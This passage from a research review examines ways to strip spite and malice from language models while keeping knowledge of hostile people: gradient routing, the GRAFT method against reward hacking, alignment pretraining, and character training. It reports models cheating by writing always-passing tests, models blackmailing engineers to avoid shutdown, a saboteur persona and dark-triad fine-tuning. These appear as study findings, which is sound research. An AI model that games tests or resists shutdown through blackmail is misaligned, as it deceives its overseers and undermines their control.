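Simulation would degrade at least as much as prediction, and a company could not use such a model to play an extortionist. Some recognition might remain, as it did in Rathi and Radford's models trained without medical text, but probably less than in those models, because hostile people mostly use familiar words.

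The loss would also spread to related subjects. In Jin and colleagues' biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the general exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in the overall score. On those subjects, the cleaned Intern-S2 without its hazardous experts scored 68.2%, while a version treated only with RMU scored 85.8%. Subjects related to malice include negotiation, criminal law and the psychology of revenge, which an agent that deals with strangers needs to understand.

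Absorption could make this worse or better, depending on what the network treats as related. A region trained on threats and abuse might also absorb polite manipulation that no classifier had flagged, much as the California dimension absorbed Oregon. If the aim were removal, this would be an advantage over toxicity filters. But the region might also absorb what the network learns from fraud investigators' reports and from novels that explain a cruel character's motives. Ablation would then delete the knowledge most useful for understanding malicious people.

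It is also unclear whether the ablated model would be less malicious, because these experiments measured knowledge of subjects such as Spanish and virology, which are not tied to a disposition.

### Keeping the full version as an adviser

A developer could try to keep both benefits by running both versions. The public version would talk to the other party and make the decisions. The full version would read the same conversation and report how likely the other party is to be hostile and what they will probably do next, but it would never write to anyone outside the system. This arrangement is an inference from the designs above, which the researchers intended for access control. Nobody seems to have tested it on hostile people.

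The closest published proposal is *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), in which a model stores its virology knowledge in a separate module. When a question activates the module, an outside mechanism detects this and checks whether the user has permission to receive the answer. An attacker who kept the module inactive would gain nothing, since the knowledge is inside it. The proposal is theoretical, and it concerns which users may have an answer rather than whether the user is an enemy.

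Cloud and colleagues also suggest watching when a region becomes active, and the same signal could help to recognise adversaries. Jin and colleagues measured a similar signal. After relocation, the router gave the copied experts 65% to 76% of its weight on text about hazardous biology, compared with at most about 20% on general text. For cybersecurity the share was only 35% to 47%. If a region for malice responded as clearly, its activity could serve as an alarm without the model having to write anything. However, the region would respond to whatever the labels had captured, and labels based on wording would again miss a swindler who writes politely.

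An adviser would mainly require extra computation, because it has to process every message. The public version cannot detect when it needs advice. This would roughly double the computation needed to process messages, though the advice itself can be short. Memory would be a smaller problem. Wybitul considers separate models impractical because a provider might need dozens of them, but an adviser requires only two versions, which share almost all their parameters. In Qwen3.5, the copies add eight experts to the 256 in each layer, or about 3%.

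In the bargaining problem, the advice could be a single number, the probability that the opponent is spiteful, and the public version could act on it without understanding spite. In a long negotiation it would need more help, because the wording of its messages has to take the opponent's motives into account. The advice could then include a written explanation of those motives, which the public version could probably use. Shilov and colleagues expect that models trained with their method, like models trained on filtered data, can use removed knowledge supplied in the prompt. They regard this as a weakness, and it would be one here too, because the opponent can also write in the conversation and could supply that knowledge.

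The adviser may be malicious, because it learned from all the text that the developer did not trust and would retain any hostile disposition that text gave it. An adviser inclined to conflict could understate the danger of a fight or see enemies everywhere. The developer could limit the harm by restricting it to probabilities and a short list of likely moves, and could check its forecasts against the outcomes of past negotiations. The adviser would also need enough post-training to give useful answers, but Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models tend to expect people to behave better than they do. A base model might therefore make a better adviser than a finished assistant.

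With an adviser, the whole system could model adversaries in default mode even though the public version does not. But the disposition the developer wanted to delete would remain in the adviser, which influences every decision. Whether this arrangement is safer than a single well-behaved model with full knowledge depends on how much the narrow channel between the two versions limits the influence of a bad adviser.

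Another option is to leave the knowledge in place and route only the disposition. Cloud and colleagues speculate that a disposition, such as a tendency towards harmful hacking, would be easy to confine to one region even if the skills it draws on also have good uses. But they warn that after that region is deleted, the rest of the network might behave unpredictably in situations the region used to handle. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to behaviour in this way during reinforcement learning.

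## Confining behaviour to removable parts of the network

When the forget set consists of text about malice, ablation deletes what the network knows about malicious people. Researchers have also routed what a model learns from its own bad actions during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The developer labels each attempt by what the model did. The method succeeds if the ablated model misbehaves less and does its task better, so it does not have to make the model ignorant of anything. Competitive games during reinforcement learning could also make a model spiteful, whatever it learned from human writing.

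### Two goals on a small grid

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares containing a diamond, which the researchers wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they did not. An episode ended when the agent reached either one, or after 32 steps. The diamond's square and the ghost's square each had a fixed probability of being under oversight. If the agent ended on one without oversight, the training procedure recorded only that it had reached one of the two, not which. The agent could see which squares had oversight, much as a real system might detect when nobody is checking its work.

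Plain reward training gave the agent −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching anything else, so a ghost without oversight earned as much as a diamond. The researchers' measure of performance reduces the value of a reward by 3% with each step. At that rate, such a ghost two steps away is worth 0.97², or 0.94, and a diamond five steps away is worth 0.97⁵, or 0.86. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to walk to ghosts without oversight whenever they were closer than the diamond. Training only on the labelled episodes also failed. With oversight below 40%, the agent never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond, however long it trained.

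For gradient routing, the researchers built a network with two modules and a gate that set how much each contributed. They rewarded the agent equally for reaching a diamond square or a ghost square. Reaching a labelled diamond updated only one module, and reaching a labelled ghost updated only the other. The gate learned to favour the matching module. Unlabelled episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the diamond module ran.

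With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as the other two did with 30%, and it still had some success with 1%. It almost never headed for the ghost, but it still walked onto it when the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Ablation had removed the pursuit of ghosts without teaching the agent to avoid them. A model without spite could also go on hurting people who are in its way, like the robber who only wants the money.

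### Routing flagged attempts to an adapter

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that violates the developer's intent, for example by editing a test instead of solving the problem. Developers use monitors to catch it, but a model that loses reward for the hacks a monitor catches can learn the ones it misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* introduced GRAFT, a method that leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which parameters training on each attempt can change.

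The developer freezes all the weights of a trained model, then adds two small groups of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Together they add about 0.7% to the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model attempts each task with both adapters on. If the monitor doesn't flag the attempt, training updates both adapters. If it does, training updates only the forget adapter, with the gradient doubled. The doubling keeps the overall pressure towards flagged behaviour unchanged. Without it, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would in effect become a penalty.

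GRAFT also changes how the training procedure compares attempts. It makes several attempts at the same problem and converts each reward r into

adjusted reward = (r − m)/s,

where m is the average reward of the unflagged attempts and s is the standard deviation of all the rewards. Suppose two flagged hacks earn 1 each, an honest success earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0. The average of all four is 0.75, so the ordinary method would count the success as +0.25 and the failure as −0.75 before dividing by s. The retain adapter, which learns only from these two, would mostly be learning what not to do. With the unflagged average of 0.5, they count as +0.5 and −0.5.

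Meanwhile, the model trains in a second environment with only the retain adapter on. This anchor training, ideally on tasks where the model cannot cheat, prepares the retain adapter to work alone. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Cloud and colleagues warned that repairing a network with ordinary training after such a deletion could bring the removed disposition back. Anchor training does the repair before the deletion. It made no clear difference in the main GRAFT experiment. In tests of a much smaller model on six toy tasks, however, leaving out anchor training reduced performance nearly to zero on two tasks and below the original model's on another.

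### Hacking before and after ablation

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B played an arithmetic game in which it might, for example, have to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, using each number once. It returned both a solution and the file that tested it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by deleting the check on which numbers it used, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every always-passing test and nothing else.

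While both adapters were on, the model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of its attempts. After ablation, hacks of every kind fell to 1.6%. On a version of the game without any way to cheat, the ablated model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training, although an appendix gives rates of 79.2% and 60.2%, a gain of 19 points. As a control, the researchers updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one. That model did equally well on the game but still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so deleting an adapter does little to reduce hacking unless routing has first concentrated the hacking there.

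The monitor's blind spots did not lead to other hacks. One likely reason is that a model already earning full reward with always-passing tests gains nothing from a different hack. The forget adapter may also have made the other hacks unsurprising, as an inoculation prompt does, or absorbed what the model learned from them. The researchers have little evidence on the last two explanations, and their early measurements did not show the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues found.

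GRAFT's results depend on the monitor and the task. In one of the toy tasks, a model earned extra reward for adding words such as "indeed" and "actually" to its sums. GRAFT suppressed this when the monitor detected "indeed", which appeared in most of the model's early hacks. When the researchers swapped which words the monitor could detect, the ablated model hacked about 60% of the time. GRAFT also failed to improve performance on a sorting task because the model came to hack on every attempt, leaving no honest attempts to reinforce. When only half of the arithmetic problems allowed cheating, inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT.

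If the forget adapter holds a disposition to cheat, the cheating should appear in other tasks too. The researchers tested the arithmetic model on two sets of programming problems, set up so that it could cheat. Its anchor training had used LeetCode problems too, but without any way to cheat:

| Share of attempts with hacks | Before GRAFT | Both adapters on | Forget adapter deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
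| Arithmetic game | 4.7% | Up to 38% | 1.6% |
| HumanEval problems | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| LeetCode problems | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |

On the LeetCode problems, the full model mostly copied the expected answers into its code, which was impossible in the arithmetic game. The forget adapter had therefore learned something broader than one specific hack. But the tendency depended partly on the format of the prompt. In four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the full model hacked about as often as the original model.

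Ablation brought hacking on both sets of problems back to roughly its original level. On these problems, GRAFT mostly prevented training from adding a disposition and removed little of what the frozen weights already contained. It might therefore do little about vengefulness that a model copied from human writing, and seems better suited to spite that develops in competitive training.

### A model that would not cheat on request

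The researchers also tried the method on Qwen3-32B, this time training it to imitate recordings of stronger models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labelled. They then gave each model 99 new tasks and told it to pass the tests without doing the work. The original Qwen3-32B hacked on about 30% of them, as did a version trained on perfectly filtered recordings. A version with both adapters but no routing hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model never hacked, and it solved as many tasks honestly as the filtered version. However, each method had only one training run. The comparison was also much less clear without the instruction, because most of the models then rarely hacked.

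When the researchers read the GRAFT model's work, they found no attempts to cheat. They point out that developers may not want this, because the model was ignoring its instructions. For adversary modelling, it means the model failed to simulate the adversary. A company that asked such a model to play an extortionist might get an honest negotiator instead. The frozen weights still contained whatever had enabled the original model to hack on request, but the ablated model did not use it.

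One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the retain adapter learned to counteract the other adapter's push towards hacking, because both were on while the model imitated honest work. The retain adapter may then have continued to steer the model away from hacking after the other adapter was removed. If so, the method created an aversion to hacking as well as leaving out the inclination. A developer who needed simulation could switch off the retain adapter too, which would restore the original model exactly.

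### Knowledge in the frozen weights

Of the methods so far, this comes closest to removing a disposition while keeping knowledge. Cloud and colleagues define a capability as the processing that a behaviour requires, such as detecting a coloured tile and finding the shortest route to it, and a disposition as the further processing that determines whether the agent goes there. In GRAFT, the original model supplies most of the capabilities, and the small adapters can learn mostly how to use them. The original weights still contain any knowledge of hacking they had before the training, and they run in default mode. By contrast, the adviser proposed for text routing keeps the knowledge in a separate version of the model.

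However, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* does not report whether the ablated model can recognise a hack. The researchers measured how often it cheated and how many problems it solved, but did not ask it to pick out the hacks among other models' solutions. Its unchanged weights are a good reason to expect that it could, but they don't guarantee it, because the retain adapter alters the activations in every layer. The 32-billion-parameter model's behaviour when told to cheat shows that such changes can have a large effect.

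Ablation also deletes some knowledge. If a model discovers a new trick during training and the monitor flags it, what the model learns about the trick goes mainly into the forget adapter. A simple test would give the original, full and ablated models the same unfinished solutions, some of them written by cheats, and ask each model to identify the cheats and predict their next step. If the ablated model did worse than the original, the retain adapter had caused damage. If the full model did better than both, the forget adapter had contained useful knowledge.

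### Telling spite from justified punishment

To use GRAFT against spite, a developer would need a monitor that flags spiteful acts but not justified punishment. Macé and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They suggest examining the reasoning behind a punishment and developing tests for spite.

False alarms could cause the model to lose useful behaviour. Suppose a model's training games contain 50 spiteful acts and 450 justified punishments, and the monitor flags 80% of the spiteful acts and 10% of the justified punishments. It then flags 40 spiteful acts and 45 justified punishments. The forget adapter would learn about as much from justified punishment as from spite, and deleting it could leave a model that lets others exploit it. The monitor in the arithmetic game missed many hacks but never flagged honest work, so that experiment doesn't show how well GRAFT handles false alarms.

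Research on people suggests how to separate the motives. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014), 111 men played 54 games, with different partners each time. In each game, the player and a bystander entrusted money to a trustee, who received a multiple of it and could return half, a quarter or nothing to one of them. The player could then pay to reduce the trustee's earnings, with each 0.10 francs spent removing 0.20 francs.

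The experimenters varied two conditions. In some games the trustee would learn of the punishment, and in others it would stay hidden. And in some games a computer, not the trustee, decided how much to return. Each motive predicts a different pattern:

| Motive for punishing | Trustee will find out | Punishment stays hidden | Computer made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | More after unfair returns | No difference | No difference |
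| Retribution | More after unfair returns | More after unfair returns | No difference |
| Spite or dislike of inequality | More after unfair returns | More after unfair returns | More after unfair returns |

Crockett and colleagues use "spite" for a general wish to lower other people's payoffs. Macé and colleagues also include the pure wish for retribution, which they call vengeful spite. Players spent more on punishing unfair trustees even when the trustees would never know, and still more when the trustees would find out, so both retribution and deterrence motivated them. The design doesn't separate spite from dislike of inequality. A further condition could do so by letting players reduce the earnings of someone who has less than they do.

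The players rated retribution low as a motive, at 1.75 out of 5 on average, and these ratings did not correlate with how much they spent on hidden retribution (r = 0.02). *Outraged AI*, in which models could pay to wipe out an unfair divider's earnings, also collected participants' reports of their emotions in each round. If models describe their motives no better than these men did, a monitor that relies on their self-reports would miss much of the vengeance.

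A monitor could use a much simpler rule in games where punishment is hidden. A punishment that the other player can never learn of cannot deter that player, so the monitor could flag every costly punishment in these games without judging motives. Open games are harder because the same act can be deterrence, vengeance or both. GRAFT would have to draw the vengeful part of what the model learns there into the forget adapter and leave the deterrent part in the retain adapter, and nobody has tested whether routing can split a single act this way. After ablation, the model should punish unfairness when the other player will find out and not otherwise, as the deterrence row of the table describes.

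Some related methods rely less on a monitor. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter only on examples of an unwanted trait. They froze this adapter and kept it attached while a second adapter learned the task from data that showed both wanted and unwanted traits, then discarded the first adapter. A developer could train the first adapter on a collection of spiteful moves and would not have to flag spiteful acts during training.

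Across nine experiments, the method was better on average than inoculation prompting at suppressing unwanted traits while keeping wanted ones, although the uncertainty was large. It also suppressed hate speech, which inoculation prompting failed to do because safety-trained models refused to produce hate speech on instruction. That matters for malice because such models would often refuse to act it out too. But Riché and colleagues did not test the method on spite. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, GRAFT did better than a version of their method.

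*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to do gradient routing without labelled examples of hacking. The method used a direction in the model's activations to set up one adapter so that it would attract hacking. It suppressed about 63% of the hacking, while earlier methods that used labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

### Games in which spite appears

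Routing can confine a behaviour only if the model shows it during training and the training reinforces it. A game that rewards a model for its own earnings would soon discourage costly punishment that brings no later benefit, so the forget adapter would learn nothing about spite. Macé and colleagues advise against the kinds of competitive training that might encourage spite, but a developer using GRAFT would use such training deliberately.

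*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a candidate. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays each player 0.4 tokens. In one version, players can then punish each other anonymously, paying 1 token to remove 3 from someone else.

In Teo's tests, the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished generous players more heavily, by 0.4 to 0.6 units for each extra token a player contributed. The 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished players who gave little. The punishment did not look like retaliation, since models that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round. Teo regards the targeting as unstable, because it also changed with the wording of the instructions. The models may have been confused about the rules, and a developer would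 have to rule that out before labelling such acts as spite.

The scoring would determine whether training reinforces punishments. If a model's reward is its own total, each punishment lowers the reward by 1 token. If the reward is its lead over the average of the other three players, a punishment leaves the reward unchanged, because the model's total and that average both fall by 1. If the reward is its lead over one particular rival, punishing that rival raises the reward by 2 tokens. Under this last rule, harming the rival would probably become common.

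Such harm would be a means to reward, at least at first, whereas spite is an intrinsic motivation. To find out whether the forget adapter had learned spite or only a good strategy for this game, the developer would have to run the full model in other games where harm brings no reward, much as the GRAFT researchers looked for hacking outside the arithmetic game. Purely zero-sum games would be poor training material because every good move hurts the opponent, so a monitor would have no way to separate harmful moves from ordinary play. Games with a separate, optional way to do harm would leave plenty of ordinary play for the retain adapter to learn from.

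The anchor games could teach the model about hostile opponents. The monitor flags only what the model itself does, so a game in which the opponent is spiteful and the model plays fairly can still update the retain adapter. A developer could fill the anchor games with scripted opponents, some that bluff and others that would rather destroy 100 units than accept half, and reward the model for what it earns against them. The part of the network that remains after ablation would then be trained to tell the two kinds apart.

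## Giving the assistant a character during and after pretraining

A developer can also leave malicious text in the training data unchanged and teach the model which character the Assistant has. The model still learns how cruel people write and act, but it learns to speak as a different character. This relies on the account of Marks and colleagues, in which a network represents many characters and post-training selects one of them. The approach is attractive for adversary modelling because the knowledge stays in the same network as the Assistant, so developers don't need to supply a control token or attach a module. But ordinary post-training also gives a model a character, and it makes models worse at predicting people in repeated games and at playing villains, so a designed character would have to avoid those losses.

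### Documents about AI systems that behave well

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether models behave the way their training text describes AI systems. It trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, at about $35,000 each, and varied only the text about AI.

The test had 4,174 questions, which a language model wrote from sources such as articles and textbooks on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, a good one and a tempting bad one. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. For each question drawn from an article, other language models wrote thousands of documents, such as news reports, lecture transcripts and film plots, about an AI system that faces a similar choice. The system acts well in one set of documents and badly in the other.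 Each set made up about 1% of one model's training text.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model on data with most discussion of AI removed. Their filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents, including stories about non-human villains such as HAL 9000. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action.

| Text about AI | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, other questions | After post-training, questions with matching documents |
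|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

In the last column, the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

Adding documents in which AI systems behave well reduced bad choices far more than removing text about rogue machines did, and the model given the added documents was still trained on that text. Many of the added documents describe a system that considers the bad action before rejecting it, so they also contain information about the goals a misaligned system might have. The filtered model was trained on almost none of this material and might be poorly prepared for an adversary that is itself an AI system, although the researchers did not test that.

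The improvement may be narrower than it appears in the table. The same language model wrote both groups of questions, and both concern the dangers that AI safety researchers discuss. When the researchers instead added novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, the models improved much less. The added documents also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, and they lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

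The study's closest test of malice was a personality questionnaire. One item is a question about whether it would be all right to destroy a rival's business as payback, and two of the four possible replies suggest sabotage or rumours. Base models trained on the good examples gave fewer Machiavellian and psychopathic answers than the unfiltered model, but post-training removed most of the differences. The item tests whether a model endorses revenge, but the study did not have the models predict what the rival would do next or play the vengeful owner.

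### The model that read more about misaligned AI

In the third row of the table, extra documents about AI behaving badly made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it surprisingly made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that more exposure to a bad behaviour makes it easier to suppress later, which is the explanation Li and colleagues gave for toxic text.

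The result depended on timing. Base models chose the bad action 67% of the time when the researchers added the bad examples only in the last tenth of base training, and 74% of the time when they added them only in the last hundredth. After the same post-training, these models still chose it 42% and 43% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model did. They saw only about a tenth as many of the added documents, so quantity could matter as well as timing.

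The model that received bad examples throughout began to behave better in the last tenth of base training, although the share of bad examples had not changed. The improvement is unexplained, and with one training run per condition, it is weak evidence that training on text about misalignment helps. It does show that a model can be trained on a great deal of text about misaligned AI without ending up more misaligned than one trained on less.

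### Reflections inside ordinary documents

*Alignment Pretraining* added third-person descriptions of AI systems. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had the assistant itself comment on the text the model was training on.

The researchers began with a constitution, a written statement of values, and a classifier that scored documents for harm. They chose all the documents the classifier flagged as harmful and enough harmless ones to match them in length. Together, these made up about a tenth of the documents. Another language model wrote a short first-person reflection for each, which they inserted at a random point after a special marker. If a web page explains how to frighten a former partner, for example, the assistant might interrupt halfway through to say what is wrong with this and cite the relevant article of the constitution, after which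 the page resumes.

The model trains on both the page and the reflection. It learns about the world from the page, including how people frighten each other, and learns what the assistant values from the reflection. Reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text. The researchers did not train the model to predict the marker, so the marker does not provide a continuous prediction of harm, as the harm tag of Maini and colleagues does.

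This design could help keep an opponent's hostile messages from making the assistant's replies hostile, because the marker identifies the next speaker. During training, the model gives the assistant's opinion directly after a hostile passage, then returns to the hostile author's voice when the page continues. A model that negotiates must similarly keep its own replies separate from what it expects of the other side.

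The data contained less malice than the harm scores indicated. When the researchers had a stronger model recheck documents with the highest harm score, it gave only about 3% of them the same score. Many of the reflections on "harmful" text were therefore probably about mild text.

### Binding the character to the assistant

Minder and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. Some models had reflections in their training data throughout pretraining, some only in its final stage, and some in both. The baselines were an ordinary model and a model trained without harmful documents.

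All the models then went through the same post-training on 300,000 single-turn conversations. The model that had written the reflections also wrote the answers in these conversations, following the same constitution and again including reflections. The researchers call this step persona binding because it connects the assistant that users talk to with the character from pretraining.

Before post-training, the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections throughout led the ordinary model by only 2.8 percentage points on questions about the constitution, a gap that could be due to chance. After post-training, it led by 11.5 points, answering 66.7% correctly. On a separate set of moral dilemmas, its lead in avoiding risky actions such as deception grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points. The ordinary model had the same post-training, so the larger lead must come from an interaction between pretraining and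 post-training.

Matching the post-training to the character mattered. When the post-training conversations had the same prompts but ordinary answers, the lead on the dilemmas largely disappeared. For the model trained on reflections throughout pretraining and again at the end, attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 39% of the time after ordinary post-training and 12% after matched post-training.

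Another experiment shows that some of the character came from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. Averaged over five articles, the model with reflections still cited that article about 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary model never cited it.

The two pretraining studies found different effects of timing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good examples only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, when measured after post-training. Minder and colleagues found that reflections added late in training made models resist attacks but did not improve their choices in the dilemmas. The documents added in *Alignment Pretraining* described situations much like those in its test, and a model may be able to learn about these quickly. Applying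 values from comments on web pages to unfamiliar dilemmas is harder and may take longer to learn. The advantage of adding reflections early appeared mainly in the larger model, so testing only the smaller one would have been misleading.

The binding was fragile under some changes. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that produces refusals, or changed the conversation format, every model became easy to attack. The models with reflections lost the most resistance, though they kept their advantage on questions about values. Further training on chemistry raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, until the researchers mixed in a small amount of the earlier safety data.

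### Learning from the harmful pages themselves

One small-scale variant bears directly on whether a model should learn from malicious text. The researchers kept all the reflections but stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents around them, and its score on the constitution questions dropped almost to that of an ordinary model.

The reflections were therefore not enough by themselves, and the model apparently also had to learn to predict the pages the assistant was commenting on. This agrees with Token Inoculation, in which models that had learned more of the hazardous answers refused more selectively. However, each variant was trained only once, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and replacing the reflections with third-person comments or neutral summaries did about as much damage.

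Minder and colleagues measured values, refusals and general ability. They did not test whether the model could predict how a hostile page continues, or whether the finished assistant could play the page's author. The first would be easy to test by comparing the models' prediction errors on harmful documents. Each post-training conversation had only one exchange, so it is also unclear whether the character would last through a long dispute.

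### Character training after pretraining

Most developers cannot repeat pretraining, but they can train a character into a finished model. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open method for this, and tested it on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as a humorous assistant's statement that it is comfortable joking about its own mistakes.
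2. In distillation, a larger model reads the constitution and answers prompts in character. The smaller model answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation then trains the smaller model to prefer the first kind of answer.
3. In introspection, the smaller model writes 10,000 descriptions of its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on them. This is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out.

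They trained eleven personas. Eight were defined mainly by their manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three involved values. One put the flourishing of humanity first, one loved all living beings, and one was a saboteur that hid malice in advice that seemed helpful.

To see what training had changed, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had another model identify the trait from the reply. Training strengthened the traits in the constitution and weakened their opposites, even though the constitutions describe only the traits the assistant should have. A constitution that promotes kindness may therefore reduce spite without mentioning it. It might also reduce traits a model needs to understand hostile people, such as suspicion. Researchers could check for this with the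 same test.

The trained personas were hard to dislodge. When told to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves, the trained models generally stayed in character more often than models given their persona through a prompt or through changes to their activations. In a second test, the original model answered a question in its usual bland style, and the trained model had to continue. The table shows how well a classifier recognised the intended persona in the continuation, where 1 is perfect.

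| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A character that persists after text in a different style might also stay kind after an opponent's insults, but the earlier text in this test was polite. Such persistence could be a drawback in simulations, because a model that keeps its own manner when told to drop it might also keep it when a company needs a convincing villain. The researchers asked the models to drop their character, but did not ask the loving one to play an extortionist.

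The saboteur persona is another way to simulate adversaries. Each persona is a separate adapter, so a company could attach a hostile one only for staff exercises. The saboteur gives harmful advice in a helpful tone, so it resembles a swindler more than the shouting villains of some role-playing models. But it is based on one written description of malice, and nobody compared its behaviour with real hostile people's.

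Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training hardly affects general ability unless the persona requires it. Most of their results support this. On a broad exam, the loving version of Llama scored 65.3%, compared with 67.4% before training, and the saboteur scored 53.9%. Under its constitution, the saboteur was supposed to mislead people, so its wrong answers do not show that it had lost the facts. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% with both benevolent personas. None of the five ability tests involved predicting what another person would do.

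### How Anthropic trains Claude's character

Anthropic first added character training to its alignment fine-tuning with Claude 3, to produce traits such as careful thinking and patient listening. It hoped that a richer character would also make the model more discerning about which tasks to avoid. Its current description of the character is much longer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have. It states that the document plays a crucial role in training, but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

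The training now tries to teach reasons as well as behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work that followed tests in which models from several companies were placed in fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on similar staged situations brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from those in its training, that model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

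A dataset of advice on difficult problems generalised better, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is because it taught ethical reasoning rather than only correct answers. They then trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about an aligned AI, which reduced this kind of misbehaviour to less than a third of its previous level. Stories had little effect on the models in *Alignment Pretraining*, perhaps because those models were much smaller or because the stories weren't combined with such documents.

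These tests measure what Claude does when it has a reason to misbehave, not what it expects a hostile party to do. The indirect evidence on how well Claude models adversaries is mixed. It played villains poorly, but in simulated nuclear crises it forecast its rivals' behaviour well. Neither result isolates the effect of character training, because the models in each comparison differ in many other ways.

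### Inducing malevolent traits with a questionnaire

The same kind of training can produce a malevolent character with very little data. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on psychological questionnaires that measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Each training example paired one questionnaire statement with a reply that strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, whichever scored higher for the trait.

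The researchers used 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and up to 64 for psychopathy. OpenAI's rules excluded 20 of the psychopathy statements from its own models. A combined version used about 140 statements. None of the examples told a model to lie or hurt anyone. The researchers then tested the models with a different questionnaire, moral dilemmas and situations in which lying would earn the model more at someone else's expense.

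| Measure | Before | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm endorsed in dilemmas where both duty and consequences forbid it | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Understanding of others' feelings, from 1 to 5 | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Absence of pleasure in others' pain, from 1 to 5 | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |

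The last row is close to sadism, which few of the other experiments measured. The Machiavellian models' self-reports showed much more pleasure in other people's suffering but no change in understanding other people's feelings. Lulla and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey of 318 people. Those with darker traits reported less sympathy but no less ability to read emotions, and narcissists reported slightly more of this ability.

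This suggests that a malicious disposition can change while knowledge of other minds stays the same. But both empathy scores are self-ratings, which don't test whether a model can predict how others feel, and models' descriptions of themselves often match their behaviour poorly. The study did not test whether the darker models were better or worse at predicting what a hostile opponent would do. They would also make poor simulators, because they overfitted to the short answers in training and so followed other instructions badly.

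The small amount of data is worrying for anyone training a good character. Thirty-six short questions and answers amount to perhaps 2,000 tokens, whereas *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that one model, Gemma, needed more than about 2 million tokens of character training before it improved. But the two figures concern different traits and models, and Lulla and colleagues could also lower the dark traits by training on the opposite answers to the same statements. A small dataset can therefore raise or lower scores, and the experiments do not show that malice is easier to teach than kindness.

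The data may have a strong effect because every example is an answer in the assistant's own voice, like the question-and-answer pairs that made models misaligned in the experiment by Vetter and colleagues.

### A good character under bad rewards

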